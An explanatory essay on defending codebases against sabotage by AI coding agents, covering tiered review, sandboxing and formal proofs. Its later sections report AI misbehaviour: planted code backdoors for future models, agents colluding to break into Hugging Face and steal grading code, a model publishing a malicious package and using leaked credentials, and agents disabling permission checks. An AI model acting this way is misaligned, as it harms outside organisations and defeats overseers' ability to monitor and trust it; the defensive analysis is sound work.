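Attackers have targeted such tools. In July 2018 someone took over the account of a maintainer of eslint-scope, part of a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, and released a version that tried to send users' files to a remote server. The malicious code could run during installation because npm let packages run scripts at that point with the user's permissions. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that more than 100,000 packages relied on eslint-scope, including those that used it only in development, and that 347 packages had an even wider reach.

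In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a sabotaged compiler could insert a back door into a program and copy the sabotage into each new version of itself that it compiled. Neither would appear in any source code. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use tools they can't trust.

A later method, David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, partly solves this problem. A tester uses an independent second compiler to build the suspect compiler from its source code, uses the result to build the same source code again, and compares the output, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler. If they match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless the second compiler contains sabotage aimed at the first. Reproducible builds apply the same idea to ordinary software by having several parties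 build the same source code on separate machines and check that the results are identical.

These methods make it much harder to hide sabotage in a build, because an attacker would have to corrupt several independent tools in the same way. But they show only that a program matches its source code. If an AI agent has planted a flaw in the compiler's source code, every untampered build will include it, so the source code still needs top-tier review. Comparing results from two compilers also provides weaker evidence if the same agent wrote both.

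### How much code rises to the top

The main objection to the dependency rule is that it could put too much code in the top tier.

A single program can rely on a lot of code. Zimmermann and colleagues found that in April 2018 the average npm package listed fewer than three direct dependencies but relied on about 80 packages, including indirect ones. The number varies greatly between languages. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) examined 50 popular projects from each of ten package collections. The average project had 83.7 dependencies in npm (including those used only in development), 80.3 in Maven (Java), 10.2 in PyPI (Python) and 1.2 in CocoaPods (software for Apple devices). A company might therefore have far more dependencies to review if it wrote its access-control service in Java than in Python, although projects in the same language also differed widely.

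Across a whole collection, though, a small share of packages supports the rest. *PyPitfall* (2025) analysed 378,573 Python packages and found that they depended on only 57,767 different packages, so about 85% of those analysed had nothing relying on them. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, attribute about 80% of the impact in their model to 0.1% of 718,750 Python packages, or roughly 700. They modelled the effects of better and worse maintenance, which spread through the same links as sabotage but may spread differently.

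This concentration makes outside code easier to check, especially if companies share the work. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting the 1,500 most relied-upon npm packages, about 0.2% of the collection, would cut the number of unvetted packages that an average package depends on to a tenth. Those 1,500 would probably have included event-stream, since only 1,165 packages had an equal or wider reach. An attacker took over event-stream in 2018 by persuading its maintainer to hand over publishing rights. But vetting has to continue as packages change, and one new release of each of the top 400 would have meant checking more than 100,000 changed lines.

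The most relied-upon packages often look harmless. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that those in Maven's collection were mostly testing frameworks and general-purpose utilities, though they were bound to find some hubs because they built their sample around the 5,000 most connected packages. *Hidden Amplifiers* (Podder, Gonzalez Arellano and Ray, 2026) lists npm packages such as inherits, which has 23 lines of code and 1,187,337 dependents, and utils-merge, which has eight lines and 227,359 dependents. A company that rated packages by their own authority would put most of this code in its lowest tier. Packages this small take little time to read, so moving them to the top tier would add less work than their number suggests.

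Podder and colleagues propose a risk score that multiplies a function's complexity and importance within its package by the logarithm of the number of dependents. The score is reasonable for accidental bugs, which are more common in complicated code, but it is a poor guide to sabotage, because an author can add a flaw to a simple function too. The number of dependents is also a poor measure of their authority. Under the dependency rule, code used by one access-control service must be more trustworthy than code used only by a million holiday calendars.

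The extra review work is harder to limit inside a company's own codebase, where files often depend on one another in circles. If file A needs B, B needs C and C needs A, all three must have the same rating. *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2013) examined 1,286 releases of 17 applications and found that 70–80% of the systems had one dominant group of mutually dependent files, called the core. In a version of Mozilla's code that Baldwin and colleagues mapped, the core contained 561 files, a third of the total. Each core file relied, directly or indirectly, on 768 files including itself, or about 45% of the codebase. If one core file needed a top rating, all 768 files would need it too.

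If the example company's 1,000 daily changes fell evenly across its files and 45% of those files rose to the top tier, 450 changes would need deep review instead of 20. The rule would have correctly identified the dangerous code, but even if the reviewers spent all of their 50 hours on these changes, they would have less than seven minutes for each, too little for a deep review.

A codebase can avoid Mozilla's structure. In another one that Baldwin and colleagues studied, the largest circle contained only 3.5% of the files, and almost 70% of the files did not depend on it. Under NIST's principle of "hierarchical trust", reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-8(10) Hierarchical Trust*, removing circular dependencies is essential when a system combines components of different trustworthiness. A company could start by breaking the circles that include its most powerful modules. According to *The Architecture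 of Complex Systems*, core files are often scattered across a system, and in some systems the core grows as fast as the rest of the code, so the company would need to map the dependencies first.

### Whether review can raise the integrity of code

Biba's reading rule causes problems for data as well as code. For example, staff request access to a system by filling in a form. The access-control service has top integrity and the form has less, so under the strict rule the service could never read it.

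David Clark and David Wilson offered a way around this in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They looked at how businesses protect their accounts and concluded that "a lattice model is not sufficient" to describe integrity, as quoted by Nash and Poland. A lattice here is an ordered set of levels like Biba's. In Clark and Wilson's model, only certified procedures may change protected data. A procedure may accept unprotected input, such as a payment that a clerk has typed in, if its certifier has established that it will reject any input it can't turn into a valid entry. The output then has higher integrity than the input. The person who certifies a procedure may not also run it.

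If passing code review made an untrusted author's change trustworthy, the company could accept code from a scheming agent, just as a bank accepts forms from strangers. Every tier system relies on some version of this idea.

For most changes, code review doesn't meet Clark and Wilson's standard, which covers every possible input. A bank's program can check that an account exists and that debits equal credits, but no list of checks establishes that a piece of code has no hidden purpose. A reviewer who caught nine in ten planted flaws would be very good but would still fail that standard. The author also chooses what code to submit and may be able to try again.

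Some narrow kinds of change can meet the standard. Meta vets its editing scripts once, which comes close to certifying a procedure. A company could also accept a pure formatting change if the code compiled to an identical program before and after. Somebody still has to examine the script or the comparison tool closely, but only once for thousands of changes.

Ordinary review is still useful even when it fails the standard. Nash and Poland describe a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that has a sensible integrity policy and still breaks Clark and Wilson's rules. Review makes a planted flaw less likely to survive, and deeper review probably reduces the chance further. A company can therefore use the dependency rule to decide that the date library needs as much review as the access-control service gets, but that much review may not be enough.

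Clark and Wilson's idea may work better on the library's output than on its code. The access-control service could treat each date from the library as untrusted input and reject any expiry date more than a year after the contractor started. A flaw in the library could then extend someone's access by months but not indefinitely. This only helps if the library can do nothing except return a date, and a library that runs inside the service can do anything the service can.

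## The case for confining or proving code instead of rating it

The company could stop the date library from doing anything except return a date, instead of reviewing it more closely. Confinement is a technical limit on what code can do while it runs, however the code is written. Formal proof establishes, before the code runs, that a program has a stated property on every input. Advocates of both methods argue that an author's intentions matter much less if the code cannot exceed a fixed limit.

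### Least privilege and object capabilities

Confinement is based on least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed it among its design principles for secure systems, slightly before Biba's report. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or an attack, and it leaves fewer privileged programs that might affect one another in unintended ways. Under this principle, Solitaire would get its window and its one file, and it could not read the user's email.

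Operating systems usually grant privileges to whole programs, which is too coarse to restrict a single library. Even if the company removed every privilege that the access-control service doesn't need, the date library would still have all the privileges that the service does need.

Object capabilities apply least privilege inside a program. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) is about separately written programs that people combine so that they can cooperate, but that may damage each other instead. In an object-capability system, code can affect something outside itself only if it holds a reference to that thing, and the reference carries the permission to use it. Code can start out with a reference, receive one from other code that already holds it, or create a new object and so hold the first reference to it. In most programming languages, by contrast, any code in a program can try to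 open a file by name, and the operating system checks only whether the program as a whole may open it. Security researchers call this authority "ambient".

In an object-capability language, the access-control service would call the date library with a timestamp and a format, and the library would return some text. The library would have no reference to any file, network connection or list of access rights, so its code couldn't use them. It couldn't get today's date unless the service gave it a clock. If it needed time-zone rules, the service could give it a read-only reference to the table of rules.

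With this arrangement, a reviewer can learn the worst that the library could do directly by reading only the few lines where the service calls it and checking which references they pass. The reviewer doesn't have to read the library or the time-zone package, and the answer stays the same if an AI agent rewrites both.

However, the programming language has to enforce the rule. Ordinary JavaScript doesn't, so a company using it would need a restricted version. A library written in a language such as C could get around the rule by reading the program's memory directly. Miller drew on two working systems, the programming language E and a virus-resistant desktop called CapDesk. But a company moving an existing codebase to such a language would have to rewrite every function that opens its own files or connections.

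### What a confined date library could still do

A confined date library with a planted flaw could still return wrong dates. The calendar page might show somebody's holiday in the wrong week. In the access-control service, an expiry date a year late would let a contractor keep access for an extra year. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the library would have lost the permission to change access rights but kept some authority over them, because the service would act on the dates the library returned.

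How much authority the library kept would depend on its callers. A one-year limit on expiry dates would reduce the harm but not remove it. The service could instead compare the stored timestamps itself and use the library only for logging, so a wrong date could not affect anyone's access. That design is safer and might need only a few lines of code.

Confinement therefore weakens the dependency rule, which put the library in the top tier because it ran with the service's privileges. A confined library that only prints log entries could return to a low tier. If the service uses the library's dates to decide who keeps access, the library would still need close review, but reviewers could concentrate on whether the dates were right.

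A confined library could also never return, or use up the server's memory. Limits on time and memory solve most of this problem, as long as the service refuses access when the library doesn't return a result.

### Sandboxed libraries in Firefox

Companies can also confine libraries written in ordinary languages by running them in a sandbox, a restricted area that the code inside cannot leave. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) presents RLBox, a framework used to do this in the Firefox browser. The renderer, the part of a browser that displays web pages, uses dozens of outside libraries to decode images, sound and fonts. Firefox already isolated the whole renderer from the rest of the computer, but an attacker who exploited a bug in a sound library could take over the renderer and, through it, the user's email account.

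Narayan and colleagues tried two kinds of sandbox. Software-based fault isolation adds checks to the library's compiled code so that it can read and write only its own region of memory. Process isolation runs the library separately from the program that uses it and relies on the operating system to keep them apart. On a sample of websites, fault isolation increased memory use by 25% and page load time by 3%, while process isolation increased memory use by 18% and page load time by 13%. The sandboxes needed the extra memory only while content loaded, and video and sound played about as well as before.

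Fault isolation slowed some other software more. When the team used it for a text-formatting library in the Apache web server, the server handled 27% fewer requests per second, and its slowest responses took 10% longer. A password-hashing library also ran considerably slower. A date library does so little work that the slowdown would probably be small, unless a program called it millions of times.

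Sandboxes give less protection when several libraries share one, because an attacker can get in through the weakest library and gain the powers of the most capable. For example, an attacker could use a flaw in an audio decoder to alter the program code that a decompression library was unpacking for a web page. The team therefore gave each library its own sandbox and divided the sandboxes further by website and type of content.

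Confinement works best on code that needs little authority. An attacker who controlled a sandboxed image decoder could at worst change how images display. Narayan and colleagues consider sandboxing the browser's JavaScript engine "largely ineffectual", because an attacker who controls the engine already controls the web application. The example company's deployment tool and access-control service have a similar problem, since any sandbox would have to leave them the dangerous powers they need to do their jobs.

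Sandboxing also adds code that needs review. Firefox's programmers had assumed that libraries return sensible values. If a library is hostile, the renderer has to check every value that comes out of the sandbox, and Narayan and colleagues made many mistakes adding these checks by hand. RLBox marks each value from the library as untrusted, and the browser won't compile until a programmer has dealt with it. Some checks are automatic. For the rest, programmers write short validation functions, and RLBox's guarantees hold only if those functions are correct. If a scheming agent wrote both the date library and the function that checks its dates, the sandbox would provide little protection. The company should rate validation functions as highly as the software they protect, which is practical because they are short.

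Narayan and colleagues designed RLBox to stop an outsider who exploits an accidental bug, but they assumed that this outsider could then run any code inside the sandbox. A hostile author can do the same, so the sandbox should hold about as well. It doesn't cover code that runs elsewhere, such as the installation script in the eslint-scope attack, so a company would have to confine its builds and tests separately. Narayan and colleagues also left out side channels, through which code can learn secrets indirectly, for example from how long an operation takes.

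### Ratings computed from the code

A company that cannot confine all its code can at least identify what the code is able to do. Google's Capslock, released in 2023, does this for packages in the Go programming language. Google's engineers labelled functions in Go's standard library with the privileged operations they perform, such as using the network, changing files or starting another program. Capslock traces the possible function calls from a package through all its dependencies and lists the privileged operations they can reach. It can also show a chain of calls that leads to each operation.

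The company could turn such a list into a provisional rating. A package that reaches no privileged operations would go into the lowest tier, one that uses the network into the middle tier, and one that starts other programs into the top tier. The company would not have to guess a module's authority from its name, as it would under Cloudflare's rules, and an author could not lower a rating just by editing a list of tiers. The analysis could also detect changes in authority. If an update gave the date library a route to the network, the company could send that update to deep review even if it was only one line long.

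This kind of analysis can overstate or understate what code is able to do. Go programs often choose which function to call only when they run. For example, a date library might write its text to any destination the caller supplies, including a network connection. An analysis that allows for every possibility may then report that the library can use the network, although the library never opens a connection. Too many false alarms would fill the top tier with harmless code. Capslock can also miss what a package does, because it can't follow calls into C or assembly code, and some features of Go let a program bypass the language's usual protections. The tool reports that a package uses these features but can't tell what the package does with them. If the author might be hostile, the company should treat such a package as able to do anything.

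The categories are also broad. Network access could mean sending a message to one internal server or to anyone in the world. More seriously, Capslock doesn't measure the authority a program has through other programs. The access-control service might only answer network requests and read a database, so its list of operations could match the report generator's. Its power comes from other systems that act on its answers, so it doesn't appear in the service's own code. The company would still need people to identify such software, perhaps with NIST's definition of critical software, and could use the computed rating as a minimum.

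### From seL4 to 123 libraries

Formal verification could help with powerful software that a sandbox can't usefully restrain. Somebody writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do, and then a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, the proof covers every input the specification allows.

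Until recently, proving code correct was too expensive for almost everyone. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a working day per line of C. At that rate, an access-control service of 5,000 lines would take one person more than eleven years, and later changes to the code would need further proof.

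The original proof covered seL4's C code, so users still had to trust the compiler. Later work extended the proof to the machine code that the processor runs. According to *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), the version for RISC-V, a family of processor designs, was the first for a 64-bit processor to have such a proof. With this proof, a sabotaged compiler could not add a back door to the kernel undetected.

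In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem showed how much easier it had become to produce proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The team started with existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof that the property held, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified it.

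The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The Russian technology site OpenNET reported in 2026 that the proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. No person could read that much, but the checker verifies the proofs, so no one has to. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

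Claude proved that each of 239 test programs exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes, the proofs apply to single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in, running on a RISC-V processor with a mathematical model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover library functions that the tests never call or faults in real hardware. Some programs needed repairs first, and Claude could not complete proofs for others.

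Most servers don't use RISC-V processors, and the same source code compiled for another processor is a different program that needs its own proof. But *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published a week after Anthropic's announcement, presented a proof that covers a whole Linux program for x86, the processor family that many servers use.

The contrast between 20 person-years and a few weeks is a little misleading, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel behaves as its specification describes, while most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. But OpenNET reports that Claude also completed a proof of the more demanding kind, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard. A company could now reasonably consider proving important properties of its most powerful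 software, which few companies could have afforded in 2024.

### Choosing the property

A proof covers only the property that somebody stated. The new no-crash proofs would exclude many accidental bugs that attackers exploit, but a scheming agent could plant a flaw that never crashes anything. Suppose the company asks an agent for a date library and a proof that covers every timestamp. What the proof excludes depends on the property that the company chooses:

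| Proved property | Could the library crash? | Could it read the payroll? | Could it return a wrong date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never crashes or misuses memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| It uses only its input and its own working memory | Yes | No | Yes |
| It always returns the correct date | No | Yes | No |

A library that never misuses memory could still read the payroll file, because opening a file normally isn't a memory error. A library that always returns the correct date could also read it, because that property covers only the result, not what else the library does along the way.

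Proving the property in the middle row confines the code, so the proof could replace a sandbox without slowing the program down. The property is nearly the same for every library that only does calculations, so the company could review one statement closely and reuse it for hundreds of modules.

The correct date is harder to specify. The library must print the true date for every timestamp, but somebody has to define the true date, including leap years and the time-zone rules of every country where the company has staff. A simpler rule, such as that a later timestamp never gives an earlier date, is not enough, because a library that printed every date a year late would satisfy it.

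Many programs have no complete specification. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that existing software depends on decades of unwritten knowledge, some of it scattered through old emails and bug discussions. It calls it foolish to have AI generate proved replacements for popular software wholesale, because the replacements would lack that knowledge. An agent asked to replace the report generator might prove its totals correct without learning that the finance team excludes refunds.

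Sometimes a short property captures most of what people care about. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a case in which the blockchain company Category wanted to guarantee that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees when it runs. A customer could understand that guarantee, even though proving it took four person-weeks in July 2025. The proof covered a mathematical model of the system, so somebody also had to make sure that the model matched the real code.

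For the access-control service, a similar property might be that nobody can read a record without a current grant from an administrator. This would rule out the late expiry date if the specification defined "current" without using the date library. It would be a good property to prove, but the company would need another to stop the service from leaking the list of administrators.

### When an agent writes the code, the specification and the proof

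Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an excellent job for AI because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the agent has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. The argument also applies to scheming agents, since the checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. But a checker can't detect whether the specification differs from what the company wanted.

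An agent that wrote the whole date library could put the same error in both *f* and *d*. The two would match, so the checker would accept a valid proof that the library returned the "correct" date. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Their company sells verification services and so benefits from this conclusion, but accidental errors in specifications support it.

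One such error appeared in a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Symbolic Software (2026) found that the specification for part of ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging encryption keys, computed a different function from the one in the standard. The error had been present for about 18 months, since the specification's first version in August 2024. The proof tool might have revealed a mismatch between the code and the specification, but a setting made it accept the relevant module without proof. A status file still listed the module as verified. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, the Cryspen scientist who had added the specification, responded in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the company explains to its users what it verifies and against which specifications. Cryspen had also begun revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

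Mismatches of this kind may be common when AI produces proofs in bulk. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the accompanying mathematical paper claimed. A theorem is usually easier to state than the purpose of a business program. An agent that wanted a mismatch could presumably make it harder to notice.

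The remedy is to have a person, or a different model that the company trusts more, write the specification before the agent starts. Axiom, a company that verifies cryptographic software, automatically checks that its proof-writing agent has not altered the theorem it was supposed to prove. Proof checkers such as Rocq can also list every assumption that a proof relies on, which would expose a module that somebody had accepted without proof. If the agent later needs a different specification, the company can treat that request as a separate change and give it deep review.

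People still have to read the specification, which can be difficult. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, engineers found it harder to write the underlying definitions than to produce the proofs. Setting the formal theorems beside their plain English versions made the review much easier. Tests can also help people check a specification. In the project with Theorem, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal specification of Python's behavior. On more than 1.7 million random programs, its results matched the standard interpreter's 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases. Random tests like these are good at catching honest mistakes in a specification, but they would probably miss an exception that an author had written for one particular input.

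Even with this extra work, proofs could save review time because a property usually changes less often than the code. The example company spends 30 hours a day on deep review of 20 changes to its two most powerful programs. If ten of those changes did not alter the specification and came with new proofs, reviewers could skip whatever the proofs covered. They would still have to look for harm that the properties did not rule out, so they would save less than 15 hours a day.

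The company could prove that the deployment tool installs only releases with the required approvals. This would rule out flaws that let other releases through, but the tool would still install a harmful release that reviewers had approved by mistake.

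## Whether coding agents would sabotage code deliberately

The access-control service deserves deep review even if its authors are honest, because an accidental flaw there could also expose the payroll. But a company that trusted its agents' motives would have little reason to deeply review a date library that only prints log entries, or to stop one agent from writing both a library and the function that checks it. How much effort to put into these precautions depends on how likely an agent is to plant a flaw on purpose, and people who have studied the evidence disagree about that.

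### Backdoors for a later model

Anthropic plans for the possibility of deliberate sabotage. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* defines sabotage as an AI model using powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The report lists eight pathways by which this could happen, including "code backdoors to help future misaligned models". A backdoor is a hidden way past a program's security.

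The worry arises because models write so much code. A model that writes critical code for an AI developer could leave a weakness in, for example, the software that monitors other models. Unlike most other kinds of sabotage, such a backdoor can cause harm long after it is planted. The model that planted it might never use it, but a more capable model could find it a year later and use it to escape monitoring. Testers might correctly conclude that the earlier model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, and tests of the later model would cover its behaviour but not the code it had inherited.

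Anthropic's estimate of the risk of sabotage depends heavily on human supervision. If models were unreliable at complex work and people closely reviewed all of it, Anthropic would consider sabotage very unlikely. If models did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, sabotage would be "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how well people monitored them. A company that stops human review of its lowest tier moves towards the second situation, at least for those changes.

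Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 distinguishes two kinds of hidden aim. A model with coherent misaligned goals pursues them across very different situations and takes opportunities to hide them. A model with context-dependent misalignment adopts a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of interactions, and elsewhere it neither pursues the goal nor hides it. Planting backdoors for a later model seems to require coherent misaligned goals, since the backdoors don't help with the current task. But a model that turned malicious in only a few sessions could also leave backdoors behind. Anthropic admits that its case against context-dependent misalignment is weaker, because it depends more on which scenarios the testers try.

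Anthropic gives several reasons for doubting that Opus 4.6 has coherent misaligned goals. Many people had used its predecessors, including for high-stakes work, without seeing the warning signs Anthropic would expect. Its training tasks also seemed too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. When Anthropic had another Claude model score the tasks from 0 to 100 for this danger, no task it managed to score got more than 18. Anthropic's researchers have also found it hard to produce a model with such goals even when they try. In one project, they used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, then needed further intensive training to stop it from readily confessing.

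The difficult case is a model that avoids any action that might expose it. Anthropic acknowledges that such a model might do nothing wrong, or nothing anybody would notice, for many months after release, but considers this very unlikely without earlier failures that would reveal the danger. A scheming coding agent that wrote good code almost all the time would be such a model, so a company that relies on Anthropic's argument is relying on those failures to happen first.

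The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) renames the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and keeps code backdoors as a pathway. It also adds an argument about reversible threats. A backdoor is reversible until somebody uses it, because a programmer who finds it can remove it. Anthropic expects a model to need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and expects its own monitoring to catch at least one of them.

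This argument is weaker the fewer attempts a model makes. If monitors catch each attempt with probability *c*, independently of the others, the chance that they catch at least one of *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ. With *c* at 10%, they would have an 88% chance of catching a model that tried 20 times, but only a 10% chance of catching one that tried once. Detection may not be independent either, since a blind spot that hides one attempt could hide them all. Another doubt, raised by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is that a dangerous attempt might not look any different from the lesser misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

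### The change from "very low" to "low"

In February Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In April it assessed Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and kept the rating at "very low" but described the risk as higher than before. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively obscured what they were doing. In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in an assessment that covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2.

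Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents, while The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) attributed it to uncertainty rather than new evidence. Anthropic's explanation partly supports both accounts. It cites "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", but adds that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The incidents had made Anthropic less sure of its reasoning without convincing it that a particular step was wrong. Anthropic doesn't mention a planted backdoor in its stated reason.

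The decision was close. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 compare a draft of the report with the company's internal messages and documents, and the instance described the higher rating as "genuinely contested inside the company". thezvi thinks "low" is right, partly because Anthropic separately gives a "low" rating to the risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model, and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

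These ratings are of limited use to an ordinary company. They concern catastrophes such as the destabilisation of global systems, so an agent that exposed one firm's payroll would not affect the ratings.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses the terms means, motive and opportunity in its *Frontier Risk Report*. For a coding agent, the means would be the skill to plant a flaw that survives review. The motive would be a lasting goal that the flaw would serve. The opportunity would be access to important code under weak enough oversight.

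Opportunity is the easiest of these to establish. The Next Web reported that by August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its production codebases.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic as reporting that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when explicitly told to. METR objected that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do without help. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR thought might miss new abilities. The problem had grown by August, when Anthropic wrote that its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

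People disagree more about motive. METR agreed that Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals in Opus 4.6, but it was uncertain about the claim that the model could not have hidden such goals from the tests. One reason was evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Another was that METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more. It considered this behaviour weak evidence of some misaligned goals, though not of coherent ones.

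METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's overall rating. It also accepted that the backdoor pathway added little risk and had no significant objection to the reasoning behind that claim. But its confidence in the overall conclusion was based partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence that the model doesn't misbehave openly, but much weaker evidence that it hasn't inserted a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

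METR had seen an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was a lighter check based only on the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions.

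### The case for doubt

Sceptics can argue that deliberate sabotage is less common than carelessness or hijacking. Developers deal with careless agents every day, and in the contest NIST described, attackers hijacked every model they tried. Nobody has a comparable record of agents planting flaws for their own purposes.

Suppose the example company merges 1,000 changes a day, or 250,000 in a working year, and 5,000 of those touch its two most powerful programs. If 1% of the 5,000 contain an accidental flaw, the company gets 50 such flaws a year. Suppose also that one change in a million is deliberate sabotage, always aimed at the same two programs. The company would then get one planted flaw every four years, compared with 200 accidental ones over the same period. However, most accidental flaws are useless to an attacker, while a saboteur would choose one that works. If only one accidental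 flaw in 200 were that serious, accidents and sabotage would cause the same number of serious breaches. So the rarity of sabotage doesn't justify ignoring it, but the case for expensive precautions depends on how often sabotage happens, which nobody has measured.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues question the research meant to tell us about that rate, comparing studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed about the water and then the bird. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

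Their criticism applies to experiments that put a model in an invented situation and report the most striking thing it did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which frontier models, acting as autonomous agents in simulated settings, sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other failures. These case studies show that a model can behave this way. Researchers would also need many ordinary tasks, and a comparison in which nothing in the scenario invites sabotage, to estimate how often it would do so at work. A model that sabotages code in one scenario also may not have an aim that persists into the next.

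Models could be scheming even if the sceptics are right that the evidence for it is poor, because a good schemer would leave little evidence. Summerfield and colleagues also wrote before the incidents of 2026, when models harmed real organisations. It is no longer possible to dismiss all the evidence as artificial, although their warning against reading too much into a model's motives still applies.

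### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR inferred that their main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored, and stealing the answers seemed to matter less.

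According to OpenAI, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

An agent with this kind of motive gains nothing from a flaw that lies unused until after the evaluation, so the break-in is poor evidence that agents would plant one. But it does weaken the assumption that separate agents can't make use of one another's misconduct. The backdoor pathway requires a later model to exploit what an earlier one left behind, and agents here did something similar within a single evaluation.

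thezvi draws a broader lesson. Anthropic's threat model concentrates on deliberate harm, whereas most of the harm at OpenAI seemed to be a side effect of agents pursuing something else, including damage to the company's training process. An agent that corrupts safety research by accident can do as much harm as one that means to. The same is true of an agent that disables a permission check in the access-control service because the check keeps blocking its task.

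### A malicious package from Claude

Anthropic's own incidents came closer to planted code. In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python package repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

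The model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic at first took this as an honest mistake but later changed its mind. Researchers showed the evidence the model had seen, piece by piece, to separate instances of Mythos 5, and those instances judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task, and that the model was reckless about the harm this might do.

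Anthropic then edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from different points. Hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility, but hardly changed what it did. A line stating outright that the model had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. When reminded of the limits of the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it had taken three more turns since.

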